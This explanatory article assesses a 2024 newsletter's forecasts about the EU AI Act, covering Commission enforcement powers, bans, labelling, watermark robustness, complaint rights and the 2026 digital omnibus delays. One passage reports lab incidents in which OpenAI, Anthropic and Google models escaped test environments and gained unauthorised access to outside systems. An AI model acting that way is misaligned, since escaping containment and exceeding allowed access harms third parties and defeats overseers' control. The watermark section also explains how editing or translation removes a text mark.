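On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order providers to reduce risks and restrict a model's access to the EU market. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". That removes much of the leeway Heikkilä described, since a company now risks a fine if it withholds its figures when the Commission asks for them.

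The Commission may not be able to use these powers well. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties.

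The first serious test of the rules came from incidents in the companies' own laboratories. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

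OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said, without naming companies, that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

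On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Reports of the planned investigations do not mention Google.

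The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If an unreleased model escapes during testing, the company can argue that the Act does not yet apply to it, however much damage it did. That defence is much weaker if the model was already on the market, because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far.

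## The March 2024 vote and what she said would and would not change

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Five days later, in *The AI Act is done. Here’s what will (and won’t) change*, Heikkilä (2024) told readers of The Algorithm to expect bans on some uses of AI, labels on AI-generated content, a way for citizens to complain and more openness from AI companies. She added a warning to most of these predictions.

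She also called the vote the law's "final bureaucratic hoop", which was wrong. The European Parliament announced at the time that legal and language experts still had to check the text and that the Council still had to endorse it. The mistake was common and appeared in the headline of DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). The Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. Heikkilä expected the law to enter into force in May, but it did so on 1 August. The start of the bans depended on that date, so her forecast for them was also too early.

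### The bans and the police exceptions

Heikkilä wrote that the EU would outlaw some uses of AI by the end of 2024. The Act's bans were due six months after it entered into force, so they would have started in November if it had entered into force in May. They took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published 135 pages of non-binding guidelines on the bans, which Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* described. Nobody could impose a fine under the Act until August 2025, when its penalties began to apply.

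Her list of bans covered AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, and systems that infer traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation. It also covered databases of faces scraped from the internet, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and live facial recognition in public places. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists two more bans from the 2024 law, on social scoring and on predicting that a person will commit a crime. The crime-prediction ban applies only when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

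One passage in this part of the newsletter is misleading. Heikkilä mentioned uses that pose a high risk to people's rights, "such as in healthcare, education, and policing", and then wrote, "These will be outlawed by the end of the year." Taken literally, this means the Act would ban software that grades exams, which it actually regulates as a high-risk system. The wording was probably careless, since Heikkilä knew the difference and described the duties of companies with high-risk systems further down.

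She also described the facial recognition ban too broadly, as a general ban on live use in public places with exceptions for the police. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the ban applies only to law enforcement. It does not cover a supermarket that scans shoppers' faces, though the supermarket has to comply with the GDPR and, in time, with the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2022 Heikkilä had reported that some politicians wanted to stop private companies too, but they did not succeed.

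Each member state decides whether to let police use live facial recognition, for example on a railway station's cameras to look for a kidnapped child. The purposes the Act permits include finding a specific abduction victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Before they start, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can begin at once and request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. The cameras still have to scan every passenger's face to find one child, which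 is the main reason people want an outright ban.

If the police search recorded footage the next day instead, the ban does not apply. The Act treats that search as a high-risk use and requires judicial authorisation linked to a criminal offence. This requirement is one of the high-risk rules, which the EU has since postponed to December 2027.

Heikkilä called the exceptions "pretty huge caveats" and cited the digital rights group Access Now, which had called the Act a "failure for human rights" because it did not ban uses such as facial recognition outright. That verdict is too harsh for live searches, where the conditions are strict and the ban applies in full unless a government acts to loosen it. It is fairer for recorded footage, because the Act never banned police from searching it, and they can search an archive for far longer than they can watch a live feed.

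### Labels and watermarks

Heikkilä's second forecast was that people would find it easier to tell when they were dealing with AI, because tech companies would have to label AI-generated content and meet the other disclosure duties she had listed in December. She called this "promising news in the fight against misinformation", but warned that research lagged far behind the law's requirements and that watermarks were still experimental and "easy to tamper with". The Irish Times (2024) made the same complaint that week and argued for restricting some AI until regulators could enforce the Act as lawmakers intended.

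Under the final law, the provider of a generative system must mark its output in a form that software can detect. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. If an advertising agency uses a commercial video generator to make a fake clip of an actor, the generator's developer adds the hidden mark and the agency adds the visible label. Heikkilä's phrase "tech companies" therefore fits the providers but not deployers such as the agency.

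The labelling duty for text is also much lighter than she implied. A deployer has to label AI-written text only if it publishes the text to inform people about matters of public interest. Even then, the text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper whose editors check its AI-written articles can publish them without telling readers. The Commission confirmed in July 2026 that companies need not label everything they write with AI (Grosereanu, 2026, *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze orice text făcut cu AI*).

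Her warning about tampering is easiest to see in a simple text watermark. A language model writes one word at a time and usually has several good candidates for the next one. A secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, and the model leans towards words from the first half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. Suppose that a watermarked text has 140:

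(140 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 5.6 standard deviations

Fewer than one human text in ten million would score that high by chance. If someone rewrites half of the words, the 100 untouched words still include about 70 favoured ones, but the 100 new words include only about 50. The total falls to 120, which is 2.8 standard deviations above the average. About one human text in 350 would reach that score, so a university that checked 35,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about a hundred. Translating the text replaces every word and removes this mark completely. Short messages are hard to check even if nobody has edited them. A 20-word message with 14 favoured words has the same 70% share as the original text, but about one human message in 17 would match it.

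Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated, but length and editing limit them too. Heikkilä thought C2PA, an open standard that attaches a signed record of origin to a file, was promising but needed far more work. The record can be very reliable while it stays attached, but a screenshot doesn't include it.

The labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026, two months after the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to follow them. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had signed the code and begun marking Claude's output worldwide. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that some users feared the marks would make the writing worse, but experts rejected this claim.

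Heikkilä was right that the law would give watermarking a "big boost", and her caveat has also held up. Southern (2026), in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, explains that a text with no detectable watermark may still come from an AI. The law allows for this weakness by requiring marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider can therefore comply with a mark that a determined person can remove. The marks will probably help more with people who share AI content innocently than with those who spread misinformation on purpose.

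### Complaints and compensation

Heikkilä also told readers that they would be able to complain about AI systems they suspected had harmed them and receive explanations of the systems' decisions. She called this "an important first step" but doubted that most people knew enough about how algorithms cause harm to use it.

The right to complain is broader than she described. Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. Complainants need not have been harmed, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that companies and other organisations can complain too. A campaign group could therefore complain on behalf of people who have never heard of algorithmic bias, which partly answers Heikkilä's doubt.

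The right to complain is also weaker than its equivalent under the GDPR. The authority has to take a complaint into account in its work, but the Act does not give the complainant a right to a decision. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if it does not. The law firm Steptoe also judges the Act's individual rights to be limited compared with those in the GDPR.

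If the bank's loan assistant from the earlier example wrongly rejects an applicant, she can ask the bank what part the assistant played and what the decision was mainly based on, because credit scoring is a high-risk use. The Act gives her no such right for most other AI systems. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, she may struggle to use the right before December 2027. If she complains, the authority can investigate the bank but cannot award her money.

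A separate law, the AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier for her to sue. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's output or its failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant now has to rely mainly on national law and the GDPR, and may have to prove what went wrong inside a system that she cannot inspect. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, covers software. But it compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for being unfairly refused a loan.

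The Act does have a rule on AI literacy, but it concerns the staff of companies that make or use AI, not the people their AI is used to judge. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, weakened that rule. Companies originally had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support its development.

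### The interview with Dragoș Tudorache

In April 2024 Heikkilä interviewed Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's co-rapporteur. He said he came to AI policy through *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. The book is a surprising starting point for a law that mostly covers products such as CV scanners and credit scores. The law addresses Bostrom's concern mainly in its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

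Tudorache defended the compromise he had negotiated, which had critics on both sides. His remark to Heikkilä about "building the plane while flying" describes the negotiations well, because ChatGPT appeared when the bill was already more than eighteen months old. It describes the next two years even better, because the Act set deadlines for companies to comply, but the technical standards for how to do so did not yet exist.

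### High-risk systems and the digital omnibus

Heikkilä was right that most uses of AI would not have to comply with the Act. She also wrote that companies in high-risk sectors would have new duties when the law came fully into force "in three years". Parliament's announcement of the vote also gave 36 months for all high-risk systems, but the final Act set two deadlines, according to the European Commission. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit had to comply by 2 August 2026. Systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, had until 2 August 2027.

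Both dates depended on technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself what the Act means by, for example, adequate human oversight, and the regulator may disagree. The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

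In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, which would have started the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council expected to agree in late April 2026, but the talks failed over how to treat AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported. They reached a deal in May.

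Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). This time 174 members abstained, more than three times as many as in March 2024. The Council gave its approval on 29 June. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the adopted text as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first set of high-risk rules would have applied. The omnibus changed these dates:

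| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks from systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test schemes ("sandboxes") for new AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
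| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes | None | 2 December 2026 |

The company with the CV tool that marks down career gaps now has sixteen more months before it must show that its data are sound. The original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began, unless their makers changed them significantly. If that cut-off moves with the deadline, a tool that goes on sale in 2027 could remain exempt from most of the rules for years.

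The missing standards were a problem, and enforcing the old date would probably have hurt small companies most. But the delay solves the problem only if the standards arrive. CEN and CENELEC published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. If those are also late, the EU will face the same choice in 2027. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, also objects to the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly give the EU more time.

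Machinery got a change of rules as well as a delay. A factory robot arm, for example, might have an AI system that stops it when a worker comes too close. Under the 2024 Act, the arm's maker would have had to follow both the EU's machinery regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery to a list of products to which hardly any of the AI Act applies directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains this change. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Commission can now write safety requirements for such AI under the machinery regulation instead. Whether the worker loses any protection depends on what the Commission writes.

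The AI Act still applies to other products, including medical devices, toys and lifts. The Commission can waive individual requirements where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

The ban on sexual deepfakes went in the opposite direction. When Heikkilä wrote her explainer, the Act mainly dealt with deepfakes by requiring labels, which do little for a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic video. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

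An app built to undress people in photographs is plainly illegal under this rule. A general image generator is illegal only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures without much technical effort, and its developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The rule also bans use, but the Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A man who makes a nude picture of a colleague for himself does not break the Act, although the company that sold him the app may, and national criminal law may apply to what he did.
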